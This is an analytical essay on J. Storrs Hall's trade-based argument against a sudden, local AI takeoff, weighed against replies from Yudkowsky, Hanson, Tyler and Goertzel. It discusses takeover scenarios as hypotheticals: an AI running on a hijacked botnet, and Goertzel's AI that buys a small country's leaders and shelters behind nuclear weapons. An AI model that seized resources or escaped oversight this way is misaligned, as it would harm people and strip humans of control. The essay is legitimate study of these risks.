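# J. Storrs Hall's economic argument for a soft AI takeoff

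## The hard takeoff scenario and how much of it Hall accepts

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argues that an AI able to improve itself would gain more by specialising in what it does best and buying the rest than by improving every part of itself alone. Its progress would then depend on its suppliers, and through them on the much larger world economy. Hall therefore thinks a sudden leap from human-level AI to an AI that dominates everyone else is unlikely.

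Hall took a doctorate in computer science at Rutgers University in 1994 and was president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation in California, in 2009 and 2010. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, the popular science world knows him best for inventions in nanotechnology. His argument from trade comes from "Engineering Utopia", a 2008 paper for a workshop at AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of a human mind). His 2007 article in the journal *Minds and Machines*, *Self-improving AI*, grew out of a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, published the same year. The article has almost no economics in it, but it shows how much of the opposing case Hall was willing to grant.

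That opposing case concerns the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. People who expect a hard takeoff usually picture minutes to months, which is too fast for anyone to correct its course. In a soft takeoff, AI advances just as far, but people and institutions have time to respond.

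Timing a takeoff is harder than the definitions suggest. Tim Tyler, who has published talks and essays on machine intelligence, points out that the "seed" of a takeoff will probably be an existing company full of people and machines. If that company is Google, the takeoff could be dated from 1996, when by Tyler's account the company formed, or from some later day that nobody will be able to identify. Several of Hall's reasons for expecting delay depend on which starting date is used.

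The word "soft" can also blur the question of how fast the change comes with the question of whether a single project pulls far ahead of the world (a local takeoff) or the whole economy speeds up together (a global one). Speed and locality can vary independently. A world economy that doubled every few weeks would change too fast for any parliament to keep up, without giving one firm control over the rest. A firm that compounded a modest lead for thirty years might end up dominant after a takeoff that nobody would call hard. In their debate of late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson used the word FOOM for a takeoff that is both very fast and local. Hall's argument from trade is mainly about whether one project can pull far ahead, while the 2007 article is mainly about speed.

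### The case for a hard takeoff

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also predicted, in a passage collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, that such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century and would be the last invention people need to make. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument with approval in his widely read 1993 essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

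Good's premises imply a better designer, but not necessarily a fast one. They also allow for each new generation being harder to improve than the last, in which case the explosion could stall. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds, roughly, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

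Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to supply what was missing with his idea of a "seed AI", a program designed from the start to understand and modify itself. It only has to be good enough at one task, writing the internal functions of an AI, whereas Good's machine starts out better than every human at everything. Each success makes the seed AI better at that task, a process called recursive self-improvement. In a passage reproduced in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Yudkowsky concludes that an AI might make a huge jump "after reaching some threshold of criticality".

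In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky illustrates the loop with a bond. If an investor spends the interest, the total collected grows linearly, as y = mt, where m is the rate of return and t is time. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, dy/dt = my and growth is compound, as y = e^(mt). Evolution working on brains was like the first case, because brains got better while the process improving them stayed much the same. Human brains working on technology gained more, since knowledge builds on knowledge, but the brains themselves hardly changed. An AI that rewrites its own way of thinking changes the process that produces the improvements. Yudkowsky expects this either to peter out quickly, because improvements stop yielding further improvements, or to accelerate explosively, which he calls going "FOOM". He argues that a soft takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right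 strength, a condition he calls a "keyhole".

The equation alone does not establish that conclusion. One reader replied under the post that m can take any value and that the formula does not distinguish fast growth from slow. This is correct, since compound growth is slow when m is small. Yudkowsky's real claim is that m will change once the AI works on whatever determines it, and he does not claim to know the exact curve. That leaves an argument from probability, which is that people would experience only a narrow range of the loop's possible speeds as gradual, much as temperatures fit for life are rare in the universe. The strength of this argument depends on whether anything keeps the loop near human speed. Another reader objected that human involvement will do so for at least the first year or decade, because humans will do all the early work on the AI and will go on building its parts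 for some time after that.

Yudkowsky gives two arguments for a hard takeoff that do not depend on the self-improvement loop. First, humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA, yet their powers differ enormously. He calls this a light hint that a machine could become far stronger once its last missing part is in place. Second, computer hardware has advanced well ahead of the theory of how to make machines think, so the right theory, once found, would run immediately on very fast machines.

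### Universality, or learning without limit

Hall accepts that a machine can improve itself without bound. Most of the 2007 article defends that possibility against the "bootstrap fallacy", a dictum with a fairly strong following in AI at the time, which dismissed the idea as a mistake. The dictum was based on fifty years of experience with programs that were built to learn and improve themselves but stalled at a disappointingly low level. The best known were AM and Eurisko, in which Douglas Lenat had a computer search for new concepts and new rules of thumb. They came closer than any other programs to the kind of learning people wanted, but they also stalled. Hall grants that the dictum is true of many particular machines and that the experimental evidence up to 2007 supported it, but whether it holds for all possible machines was still an open question.

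He puts that question in terms of "universality", borrowing the word from the theory of computation, where a universal computer is one that can carry out any computation at all. A universal learner, in Hall's sense, has reached a level of capability at which it can improve itself without limit. Two other abilities look similar. If people can build an AI as clever as a person, and that AI can build another, it does not follow that either can go on climbing. Nor is speed the same as universality. Hall reckons that ten years after the first human-level AI the same software, on hardware of the same cost, would run a thousand times as fast. It could read an average book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks, and there might still be things it could never learn. (The thousandfold figure assumes that computing power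 doubles every year. With a doubling every eighteen months it would be about a hundredfold.)

Besides the record of stalled programs, Hall considers two arguments against universality. The first is that neither chimpanzees nor humans show runaway growth. Chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and humans learn rapidly in childhood but then settle into a stable view of the world. The second concerns inductive bias, the built-in preference for some hypotheses over others that any learner needs in order to learn from limited data. A stronger bias speeds up learning but narrows what can be learned, so any learner quick enough to be useful must have a limited range.

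On the other side, Hall offers half a dozen considerations, some much weightier than others. Evolution faces the same search problem as Lenat's programs and should have got stuck at single-celled life, but it did not. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proved that one method of prediction will find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can run the method exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations. He also thinks it takes a difference in kind to explain the gulf between humans and their nearest relatives, and a general, unlimited ability to learn would be such a difference.

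Hall finds the argument from the scientific community most compelling. A single scientist has a slow, finite memory and a few decades to use it. Science as a whole has none of these limits, and there is no ceiling in sight on what it can learn. Individuals get stuck with the wrong bias, but a community can try many biases until one fits some part of reality, which answers the argument from inductive bias. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and organise them as a scientific community, and that community would be universal. Hall concludes flatly that "the universality hypothesis is true".

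That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, since there may be a ceiling nobody has hit yet. The argument's implication for speed matters more to the takeoff debate. If the learner without limits is a community, then the only known example of unbounded self-improvement took centuries and many people, and a lone program in a basement would not qualify as such a learner. Hall is less sure about a lone program of genius. He leaves open whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one at 140 or 200 "would improve itself in an exponential takeoff".

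### Why Hall expected delay

Hall accepts the principle but gives practical reasons for "a lack of alarm". He estimates that in 2007 only the world's top ten or so supercomputers could run a human-level AI. Each cost millions of dollars and was needed for other work, and the whole of Blue Gene, IBM's flagship, would have run only one ordinary mind. The software did not exist either. Even with a complete theory of the mind, which nobody had, turning it into programs would take years, and the early versions would be slow and full of bugs. Automatic programming was among the least developed branches of AI, so Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", a forecast that has held up poorly on programming. He adds that people have the processing power of a thousand supercomputers in their heads, yet they take years to grow up and another decade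 to become expert in a field such as AI.

Hall's remaining reason follows from the argument about science. He argues that self-improvement can build on itself without limit only once AIs are as able as working researchers and numerous enough to form a community. *Beyond AI* adds, in a passage Tyler quotes, that the first AI computer scientist would be one more scientist in a field already working on better AI, and "that won't speed things up much".

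Tyler agrees with Hall's general conclusion but finds many of the reasons weak. He notes that believers in a fast takeoff can accept most of them as descriptions of the years before the takeoff starts. This is right about scarce hardware, missing theory and buggy early versions, which delay human-level AI but don't slow what comes after it. Hall's point about training does concern what comes after, but Tyler replies that machines may mature faster than people, and that once a machine has matured, its owners can copy it. Even if training one expert takes a decade, the copies don't need to repeat it.

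Copying also weakens the requirement for a community, since anyone who can run one AI researcher can run as many as the hardware allows. By Hall's figures, though, the hardware would allow only one at first and a thousand ten years later, which is a soft takeoff by any definition. The takeoff would not be soft if computing power were already plentiful when the software arrived, as Yudkowsky expects. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about whether computing power or the knowledge of how to use it is scarce when human-level AI appears, and Hall thought in 2007 that both were.

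### The four stages

*Beyond AI* divides AI development into four stages, which are hypohuman (below the human range), diahuman (within it), epihuman (somewhat above it) and hyperhuman (far above it). In "More on the AI takeover", a post for the Foresight Institute, Hall replaced these terms with joke species names that do not match them exactly. *Robo insectis* has rote, hand-coded skills, like a robot vacuum cleaner. *Robo habilis* can do service jobs. *Robo sapiens* can do whatever any human can, including AI research. *Robo googolis* is a group of the best *sapiens* wired together in a box and running at accelerated speed. It is about equal to Google, by which Hall means the company and its search engine together.

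The two middle species both fall within the human range, and Hall uses the distance between them to argue against an analogy he quotes from the economist Robin Hanson. In it, the tasks machines can do are a rising sea and human jobs are the land. If much of the land is a flat plateau, a small further rise floods nearly all of it at once. Hall replies that the plateau slopes, because human ability ranges from *habilis* to *sapiens*, and that AI will need "at least a decade, maybe two" to cross that range. He also expects AI to cross it unevenly, because computers get cheaper much faster than robot bodies do. For a while, office workers might lose their jobs to "beige boxes" while manual workers still cost less than a capable robot. This fits poorly with the earlier forecast of secretaries and truck drivers, and the post's only evidence for the decade or two is the width of the range.

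Hall argues that one *Robo googolis*, near the top of his ladder, "can't take over the world, any more than Google could", and that people would quickly stamp out an AI that behaved antisocially at any earlier stage, since it would have no rights to protect it. The comparison is useful because Google employs thousands of very able people and still has to obey courts and please customers, so being smarter than a person doesn't automatically put something in charge. But Google's employees also restrain it, because they have their own consciences and loyalties and can resign or talk to the press. Copies of a single AI might not restrain it in this way. People would also have to notice an antisocial AI in time to stamp it out. Hall himself allows that an AI could take over at the next stage, *Robo unclesammus*, named after the United States government, but he doesn't estimate how long a *googolis*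 running at accelerated speed would need to get there.

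## Hall's argument from trade, and the direct replies

Hall presented the economic argument at AGI-08 as "Engineering Utopia" and reprinted the analysis in February 2009 in *Singularity, part 3*, a Foresight Institute blog post. He considers a takeoff from the position of a single AI that has to decide how to spend its time and money.

Hall starts from human culture, which, like the scientific community in his 2007 article, keeps improving itself even though its individual members hardly improve. He models this growth simply, as reinvestment. A society puts part of what it produces into research and earns a return on it, much like interest. Like any other investor, an AI in the economy chooses how much to reinvest and what to spend it on.

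### The charge of circularity

Hall's first objection is that many overnight scenarios "seem to assume hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point". People who expect such a takeoff often suppose that an AI, being software itself, would be much better than humans at improving its own code. Hall doubts this for two reasons. First, programmers quickly turn advances in software into tools for other programmers, so if machines found programming easy, narrow programs would already have made human programmers drastically more productive. In 2009 Hall saw steady progress but "no huge explosion". Second, the hardest part of programming is deciding what a large program should do and how to organise it. That takes the full range of mental abilities, so an AI's programming skill should roughly match its general competence. An AI that could transform itself overnight would therefore already have to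 be far above the human level, which is what the overnight transformation was supposed to explain.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, cites "Engineering Utopia" for this objection and calls it a kind of "Catch 22". The phrase does not appear in Hall's 2009 reprint. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, guesses that a system needs roughly human intelligence to start improving itself, but he can't rule out a lower starting level. He also says human level might be too low, because human programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

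Tim Tyler's views in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* suggest a different reply. He denies that human-level intelligence really exists, because machines overtake people in one domain at a time. They were already better at chess and at factoring large numbers. The reply would be that by the time an AI matched people at its weakest skill, it would be far ahead of them at many others, so an argument for a takeoff would not need to assume that lead. Tyler himself draws a conclusion closer to Hall's, that gradual overtaking makes a sudden jump less likely.

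The charge works against scenarios in which a merely human-level program becomes overwhelmingly powerful by the next morning, but not against a loop that starts with small gains and builds on them, which is slow at first but not circular. Hall's evidence about programming is also out of date. Programs that greatly speed up human programmers now exist, so by his own reasoning programming was easier for machines than it looked in 2009. But people all over the world use these programs, as he expected, and the benefit hasn't been confined to a single AI.

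### Earning a living

An AI in the general economy would need capital, power, space and communications, like any other business. Hall concludes that it could reinvest at most its profit margin in itself, which he puts at 10 per cent, a figure he considers generous. By his estimate, about 1 per cent of Americans are scientists or engineers, and about 1 per cent of those work in fields related to cognitive science. That means about one person in ten thousand works on improving AI, and the AI's 10 per cent would be a thousand times that share.

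Hall considers two ways around the limit. An AI running on a laboratory's equipment could spend all its time on itself, but laboratories don't have much equipment. An AI could also run on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but Hall doubts that it could spare more than 10 per cent of the botnet's resources for basic research. One reason he gives, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of *Beyond AI*, is that the AI would have to fight to keep the computers while using them for research.

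The arithmetic is the same as for Yudkowsky's bond, except that the investor now reinvests only part of the interest. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post Yudkowsky referred Hall to in the comments under the 2009 reprint, gives the example of an investor who earns 5 per cent a year and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest, so the money grows by 0.8 × 5 = 4 per cent a year. In general, if s is the share reinvested and r is the yearly return, growth is s × r and the doubling time is ln 2 / (s × r). To illustrate with figures that are not Hall's, if r is 100 per cent a year, an AI that reinvests everything doubles its capability in 0.69 years, or about eight months, while one that reinvests a tenth takes 6.9 years.

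Having to earn a living could therefore turn a takeoff of months into one of years. But it can't guarantee a slow takeoff, because a higher return can offset a smaller reinvested share. If r were 1,000 per cent, the AI that reinvested only a tenth would also double in eight months.

Tyler replies that a superintelligent agent might have a very large income, and a small fraction of that would still be "an enormous R&D budget". The size of the income doesn't affect the growth rate in the formula s × r, but it does matter in the rest of Hall's analysis, where progress depends on the number of researchers. Hall estimates that 30,000 people work on improving AI, so an AI whose copies did the work of 300,000 people could match the whole field by assigning a tenth of them to research.

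Tyler's reply is correct about an AI that is already rich, but it doesn't explain how the first one gets rich. A superintelligent agent with a huge income is well past the start of a takeoff, and Hall's limit matters most at the start. Even then, the profit margin doesn't cap research spending, because a company can spend far more than its profit if investors expect a return. An AI that had just reached human level would probably attract many investors.

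### Buying chips from Intel

Hall next considers what the AI should buy with the money it does reinvest. In some hard takeoff scenarios, the AI redesigns its own hardware. Hall replies that it would get a better upgrade for the same effort by specialising in what it does best and trading for the rest. An AI that isn't a hardware expert should do other work, perhaps software, and trade for better hardware, while one that is should design hardware for the market and buy its software.

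The argument rests on comparative advantage, which Hall explains in *Beyond AI* with a skilled worker and a neighbour named Joe. In an hour, the worker can make eight widgets or four of the more complicated doohickeys, while Joe can make only one of either. The worker is better at both, but gives up two widgets for every doohickey, while Joe gives up only one. If the worker spends eight hours making widgets and Joe spends eight making doohickeys, they can swap twelve widgets for eight doohickeys. The worker then has fifty-two widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe has twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. Hall infers that AIs and people will keep gaining from trade with each other even if the AIs become much more productive.

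They will gain something, but the example doesn't show how much. If the worker became a thousand times as fast at both jobs and Joe stayed the same, the same swap would save the worker 1.8 seconds a day instead of half an hour, so the worker could stop trading with Joe and lose almost nothing. Comparative advantage alone therefore can't keep a very powerful AI dependent on the economy.

Hall's stronger reason is the amount of work that goes on outside the AI. He assumes that the 30,000 researchers together improve AI at the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend of rapid improvement in computer chips. Each person then contributes an improvement of 0.002 per cent a year. At that rate, an AI equal to one person would need about 35,000 years to double its ability alone. Hall says it would do much better to hire itself out as an accountant and buy new hardware every year with its salary.

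The AI would have reason to stop trading only if its own efforts could match Moore's law. Hall argues that it will never reach this break-even point, because the point keeps moving. Once human-level AI costs less than a comparable human, other people will use it too. The number of minds working on computers and cognitive science will rise everywhere, and the market will improve as fast as the AI does. "You may improve your chip-building ability," according to the Foresight Institute post, "but so will Intel". An AI that insisted on making everything it needs itself would fall further behind over time.

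Tyler agrees that a superintelligent AI would start by buying its hardware. If it had ideas for improving Intel's chips, the obvious step would be to share technology with the company. But Tyler imagines antitrust regulators blocking that partnership. The AI might then get impatient with Intel's slow progress, develop its own chips and overtake the company despite Intel's head start.

Which of them is right depends largely on the scale of the AI compared with its suppliers. Suppose, again with figures that are not Hall's, that an AI does the work of 100 engineers and needs ten inputs, such as chip designs, memory and cooling, and that 10,000 engineers elsewhere are working to improve each one. If the AI tries to improve all ten itself, it can put the work of 10 engineers into each, 0.1 per cent of the outside effort, so it should buy the inputs instead. Now suppose the owner runs enough copies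 to do the work of a million engineers. The AI can then put the work of 100,000 engineers into each input, ten times the outside effort. If engineering effort is all that matters, Tyler's AI overtakes its suppliers.

Hall would reply that the suppliers can hire the same AI. If the suppliers of each input also hired 100,000 engineers' worth of it, they would have 110,000 engineers against the AI's 100,000, and buying from them would again be the better choice. This restores Hall's conclusion only if the owner rents the AI out as freely as it uses the AI itself. The owner has good reason to do so early on, when it needs money and can't match its suppliers, but it has less reason once it can outdo them and might then keep the copies for itself.

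In the meantime, the AI's owner would need many computers to run a million engineers' worth of copies, and would have to get them from the companies it hopes to overtake. Those suppliers could charge more or ask for the AI's labour in return. Their factories and practical experience would also take time to reproduce, even for a much larger team of engineers. But Hall lists as "bad news" that AIs might differ in ability much more than people do, and that these differences might depend more on an early lead in the race for resources. If so, a supplier with a slightly worse AI might not keep up.

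Selling the AI to suppliers would also make the whole economy faster. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a feedback loop in which AI does all the cognitive work of research and development at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and other semiconductor companies. Better chips make the AI more capable, and it then designs still better chips. The companies can keep trading with each other, so no single one has to pull ahead. But a customer that buys from suppliers in this loop isn't limited by the speed of human engineers. Trade with suppliers who use AI therefore gives much more support to Hall's claim that one project won't dominate than to his expectation of a slow takeoff.

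Trade between AIs and people raises a similar difficulty. According to prhodes's Alignment Forum wiki entry, *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, "Engineering Utopia" predicts that AIs will trade with humans while there are few AIs, but will eventually trade only among themselves and advance well ahead of people. This is hard to reconcile with the promise of lasting mutual benefit in *Beyond AI*. In that future, Hall's argument against autarky would still hold for each AI, but the AIs as a group would be self-sufficient, and people would have lost most of the influence they had as suppliers.

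### One more scientist

The first AI computer scientist would be only one more researcher, so Hall expects a noticeable acceleration only when AIs' combined work on AI begins to rival that of human researchers. Before then, he thinks any acceleration is more likely to come from the money and talented people that a widely recognised breakthrough would attract to the field.

Tyler objected that an owner can copy such a researcher, but Hall had considered copying in his 2009 post. He imagines 30,000 cognitive scientists who build an AI that can do their job, make 30,000 copies of it and resign. The money for their salaries goes to renting commercial servers for the copies. At first the AIs do as much research as the people did. But computing gets cheaper at the pace of Moore's law, so the same money pays for more AI researchers every year. The AIs also improve their own software, which Hall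 assumes doubles the rate of growth.

After ten years, by Hall's figures, the AIs would do the work of about 5 billion people. The calculation appears to use a continuous growth rate of 0.6 a year for hardware and another 0.6 for software:

30,000 × e^(1.2 × 10) ≈ 4.9 billion.

The AIs' output would grow about 3.3-fold each year, doubling every seven months. Hall calls this an upper bound on self-improvement "given current realities". He expects actual growth to be slower because most technologies run into diminishing returns, and because processors, memory, disks and communications improve at different rates, so the slowest would hold back the rest. He also doesn't expect everyone in a field to resign and spend their salaries on servers.

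The calculation answers the simplest version of Tyler's reply, since even 30,000 copies don't produce a takeoff overnight. But it isn't a true upper bound, because it keeps the budget fixed at 30,000 salaries, although Hall expects a breakthrough to attract more funding. It also assumes that the price of computing falls at the usual rate for the whole decade, even though millions and then billions of AI minds could be working to make computers cheaper. Earlier in the same post, Hall says that cheap AI labour would make prices fall faster than the current trend, in which case the 5 billion could arrive well before the end of the decade.

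Copying also weakens Hall's claim that his conclusion about solitary self-improvement is "very robust". He says it would hold even if the AI reinvested everything and Moore's law needed only 1 per cent of the researchers he estimated, or 300 people. One AI would still be far behind them, but 300 copies working full time on research would match them. Hall varies the reinvestment share and the size of the field but not the number of copies, which an AI's owner could change most easily.

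The number of copies the owner could run depends on the price of hardware. The necessary hardware would be very cheap if a mind needed much less computing power than a brain seems to use, just as an aeroplane needs far fewer moving parts than a bird. Hall attributes this possibility to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. If Minsky was right, almost every business or university computing centre could already have run a human-level AI in 2007, and someone who found a simple enough learning algorithm would have plenty of machines to run it on. Hall suspected that Minsky was closer to the truth than most AI researchers recognised. But he still expected computing power to limit any AI capable of runaway improvement, because he thought it would need to search through many possible solutions, which takes a lot of computation.

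### Goertzel's semihard takeoff

In *Beyond AI*, Hall predicts that a full decade will probably pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and AIs that are significantly more capable than people. He calls this a crucial period that "no one person, group, or even school of thought will control".

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who co-edited the AGI-08 proceedings, expects a somewhat faster change than Hall does and is less sure that nobody will control it. In *Semihard Takeoff* (2014), he agrees that an AI is unlikely to go from below human level to far above it in five minutes. People would probably notice if it began ordering a lot of new hardware or using the network in unusual ways. One reader objected that researchers often leave AI systems running unattended for months, and that some researchers might want a rapid takeoff. Goertzel thinks an AI would more likely take about five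 years to go from human level to superhuman, with help from people and institutions.

Goertzel's AI begins much as Hall's does, by earning money. It trades on the financial markets, where it finds patterns better than people do. But it then uses its wealth to buy the support of a small country's leaders. Goertzel's example is Azerbaijan, which becomes a stronghold with its own nuclear weapons. The AI pays people to work for it, sells software, patents inventions and keeps improving itself. Goertzel doubts that the United States would risk a nuclear war with a peaceful country "just for being smart and getting rich".

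The two forecasts differ by only about five years, but trade has opposite effects in them. Hall thinks dependence on suppliers will keep any one AI from getting far ahead of the others. Goertzel thinks this dependence is temporary, and that trade gives the AI the money and protection it needs to become self-sufficient. He doesn't explain why rival AIs wouldn't compete away its profits in the markets, as Hall's argument implies they would. But if one AI did keep a lead for several years, the need to buy from others wouldn't stop it from becoming dominant.

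Goertzel is more worried about the years in which the AI still needs people. During that time it would have to bargain for what it wants by doing things that some humans want, some of which would be very harmful to other people.

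## Hanson's economic case and Yudkowsky's answer

Goertzel's forecast depends on one AI keeping its lead for years while it trades with everyone else. Hanson thinks such a lead very unlikely. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the blog posts from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, and the transcript of a debate Hanson and Yudkowsky held in person in 2011. Hall contributed no posts, although the bibliography lists his "Engineering Utopia". Yudkowsky was answering Hanson, so his replies apply to Hall only where Hall makes the same argument as Hanson.

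### Growth modes

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson starts by dividing human history into three growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. The hunter-gatherer population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million in two million years, doubling roughly every 250,000 years. Farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, and industry cut it to about 15 years. Each transition took less time than the economy had needed to double once under the previous mode.

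The last two switches sped up growth by factors of about 250 and 60. If the next one does the same, Hanson expects the world economy to double every week to every month. Dividing the current doubling time of fifteen years by his factors gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months. Even if it doubled every three months, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year. If the switch were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear break from the trend, and two years later it might have grown a millionfold.

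Hanson argues that no improvement to a single sector could do this, because repeated improvements to one part of a large system yield less and less. Human labour is different, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and the machines that replaced it would not need to be cleverer than people. His favoured way of replacing it is whole brain emulation, scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a program. Firms could then copy trained workers instead of waiting for children to grow up. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the price of computing, and a growing economy would put more money into better computers.

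Hanson's takeoff is therefore global but not soft. He agrees with Hall that no single project will outpace the rest of the world, but he expects much faster change than Hall does.

### UberTool and autarky

Hanson begins explaining his doubts about a local takeoff with a thought experiment, "Fund UberTool?". A venture capitalist reads a business plan from UberTool, an imaginary firm that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The firm plans to spend millions on using the tools this way. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what could convince the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He says that tools that help improve other tools are common, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three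 such bursts in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The nearest real case Hanson knows of is that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thinks Engelbart failed because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thinks he failed because the team's output did too little to increase its ability to produce more. The case fits both explanations, and one failure is weak evidence about an event that Hanson considers extremely rare.

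In "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay he excerpted for the debate, Hanson suggests why plans like UberTool's seem plausible anyway. He thinks futurists overrate self-sufficiency because their ideal community is still the small, independent tribe in which humans evolved. They imagine space colonies that need almost nothing from Earth, although a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants one. A local takeoff requires a technology whose progress depends only on advances within it. One small group must be able to keep producing those advances at will, and they must be enough on their own to let the group take over the world. Hanson accepts that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but small groups that trade are too, and those groups remain far ahead.

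Yudkowsky offered ordinary computers as a counterexample. Sending data costs almost nothing, yet the typical computer did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to specialised machines far away. Hanson noted a few days later that computing was becoming less local. He was right, and the largest AI models now run in remote data centres.

Yudkowsky has a better reply in "Total Nano Domination". He concedes that dependence on suppliers limits what anyone can do with a powerful machine today. If someone sent a modern computer back to 1950, its new owner probably couldn't use it to take over the world, because the computing industry relies on a chain of chip factories. But a nanofactory, a machine that can build almost anything from molecules, could build copies of itself and would need no such chain. Its owner could turn a small lead into a large one before rivals caught up. If such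 machines existed, Hall's advice to buy chips from Intel would be wrong. Hanson doubts that they would come so easily. He thinks fully automated manufacturing might need full AI first, and even then different groups might automate different steps and ship parts to each other.

### How Hall and Hanson compare

Hall and Hanson both expect an AI to rely on trade and on other people's innovations. Hall bases this on what a single AI should make and what it should buy. That choice depends on how the AI compares with its suppliers, so his argument could fail if one owner had enough copies of the AI. Hanson asks how often a small group has outgrown everyone else by improving its own tools. His argument depends less on the number of copies, but he has to assume that AI will spread much as earlier technologies did.

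They also disagree about what will arrive first. In the *Spectrum* article, Hanson uses the rising sea, an image Hall quoted and disputed, to describe how machines affect wages. Machines replace people at some tasks and make other tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists and designers. Hanson thinks the gains have outweighed the losses so far, but that this could change if the water reached a wide plateau of tasks. He expects a plateau if the cheapest smart machines are brain emulations, because their relative abilities at most tasks would be close to those of people.

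Hall expects a gradual takeoff, and he doesn't expect emulations to come first. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book about an economy of emulations, and Hall replied in the comments. He called the conclusion that there will be no FOOM "likely right", but considered it "very shaky" to predict that emulation would arrive within a century and AI would not. Events have favoured Hall on this point, since today's AI doesn't come from scanned brains. Hall compared the acceleration he expected with that of aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris. Success attracted money, which brought more success, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes.

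Hall had also chaired a workshop at AGI-09, where Hanson and the roboticist James Albus spoke in the session on economics. In the Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement*, Hall sums up the session by saying that if a human-level AI cost $1 million in 2020, it would cost $1,000 in 2030 and $1 in 2040, "give or take a decade". People would then need capital, because they could no longer make a living by working.

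These prices halve every year, so $1 million would buy one AI in 2020, a thousand in 2030 and a million in 2040. That fits a soft takeoff in that people would have twenty years to adjust and anyone could buy at the same price. But the labour market would have much less time. Suppose an employer would pay $100,000 for a machine that replaces one worker. The machine's price would fall from ten times that amount to a tenth of it in under seven years.

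The list also assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper at its old rate while AIs take over more of the work of improving computers. Hanson expects progress in computing to speed up as this happens, and Hall says elsewhere that cheap AI labour would make prices fall faster. The price of a human-level AI also does not indicate how capable the best AI will be. By 2040 a company with $1 million could run a million human-level minds, or perhaps something much smarter on the same hardware.

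### Whether AIs can trade their improvements

Yudkowsky thinks AIs may have little that they can usefully sell one another. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", he first questions whether they would specialise. He compares a human skill, which many parts of the brain produce together, to a toaster, which takes a whole economy to produce. An economy that could make only toasters would be strange, and he thinks an AI that matched people at biology research would likewise be able to learn many other jobs. But people can also learn many jobs and still specialise, because comparative advantage applies even to workers with broad abilities.

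Yudkowsky's point about sharing knowledge is stronger. Two AIs that see the same apple may form concepts of it that are useless to each other, even if they run the same code, and the problem is worse if their designs differ. In 2008, programmers who wanted a new AI to learn something usually gave it raw examples rather than importing what another program had learned. Improvements to an AI's code might be just as hard to transfer. An AI that could understand and adapt a rival's improvement could already do AI theory, and he expects the takeoff to be under way by then. Each project would therefore keep the gains from its own improvements, and those gains would compound.

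Hanson replies in "Shared AI Wins" that almost every technology starts in a confusing variety of forms and then settles on a few standards. Researchers with grand visions pursue incompatible designs, but commercial developers try much harder to share. He also distinguishes an AI's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (the many smaller parts and the knowledge that developers can add piece by piece). If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead.

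A local takeoff would need many powerful architectural insights in close succession, and Hanson sees no evidence of such a series. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it only about a millionfold, which he considers nowhere near enough. His judgment makes sense if the project starts as the equivalent of one person in a world of billions, but not if it starts with thousands of copies.

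Yudkowsky's barrier doesn't apply to chips, whoever is right about standards. An AI can use a processor without sharing any concepts with the company that made it. Even if incompatible designs kept software improvements private, every project could still depend on the same hardware suppliers.

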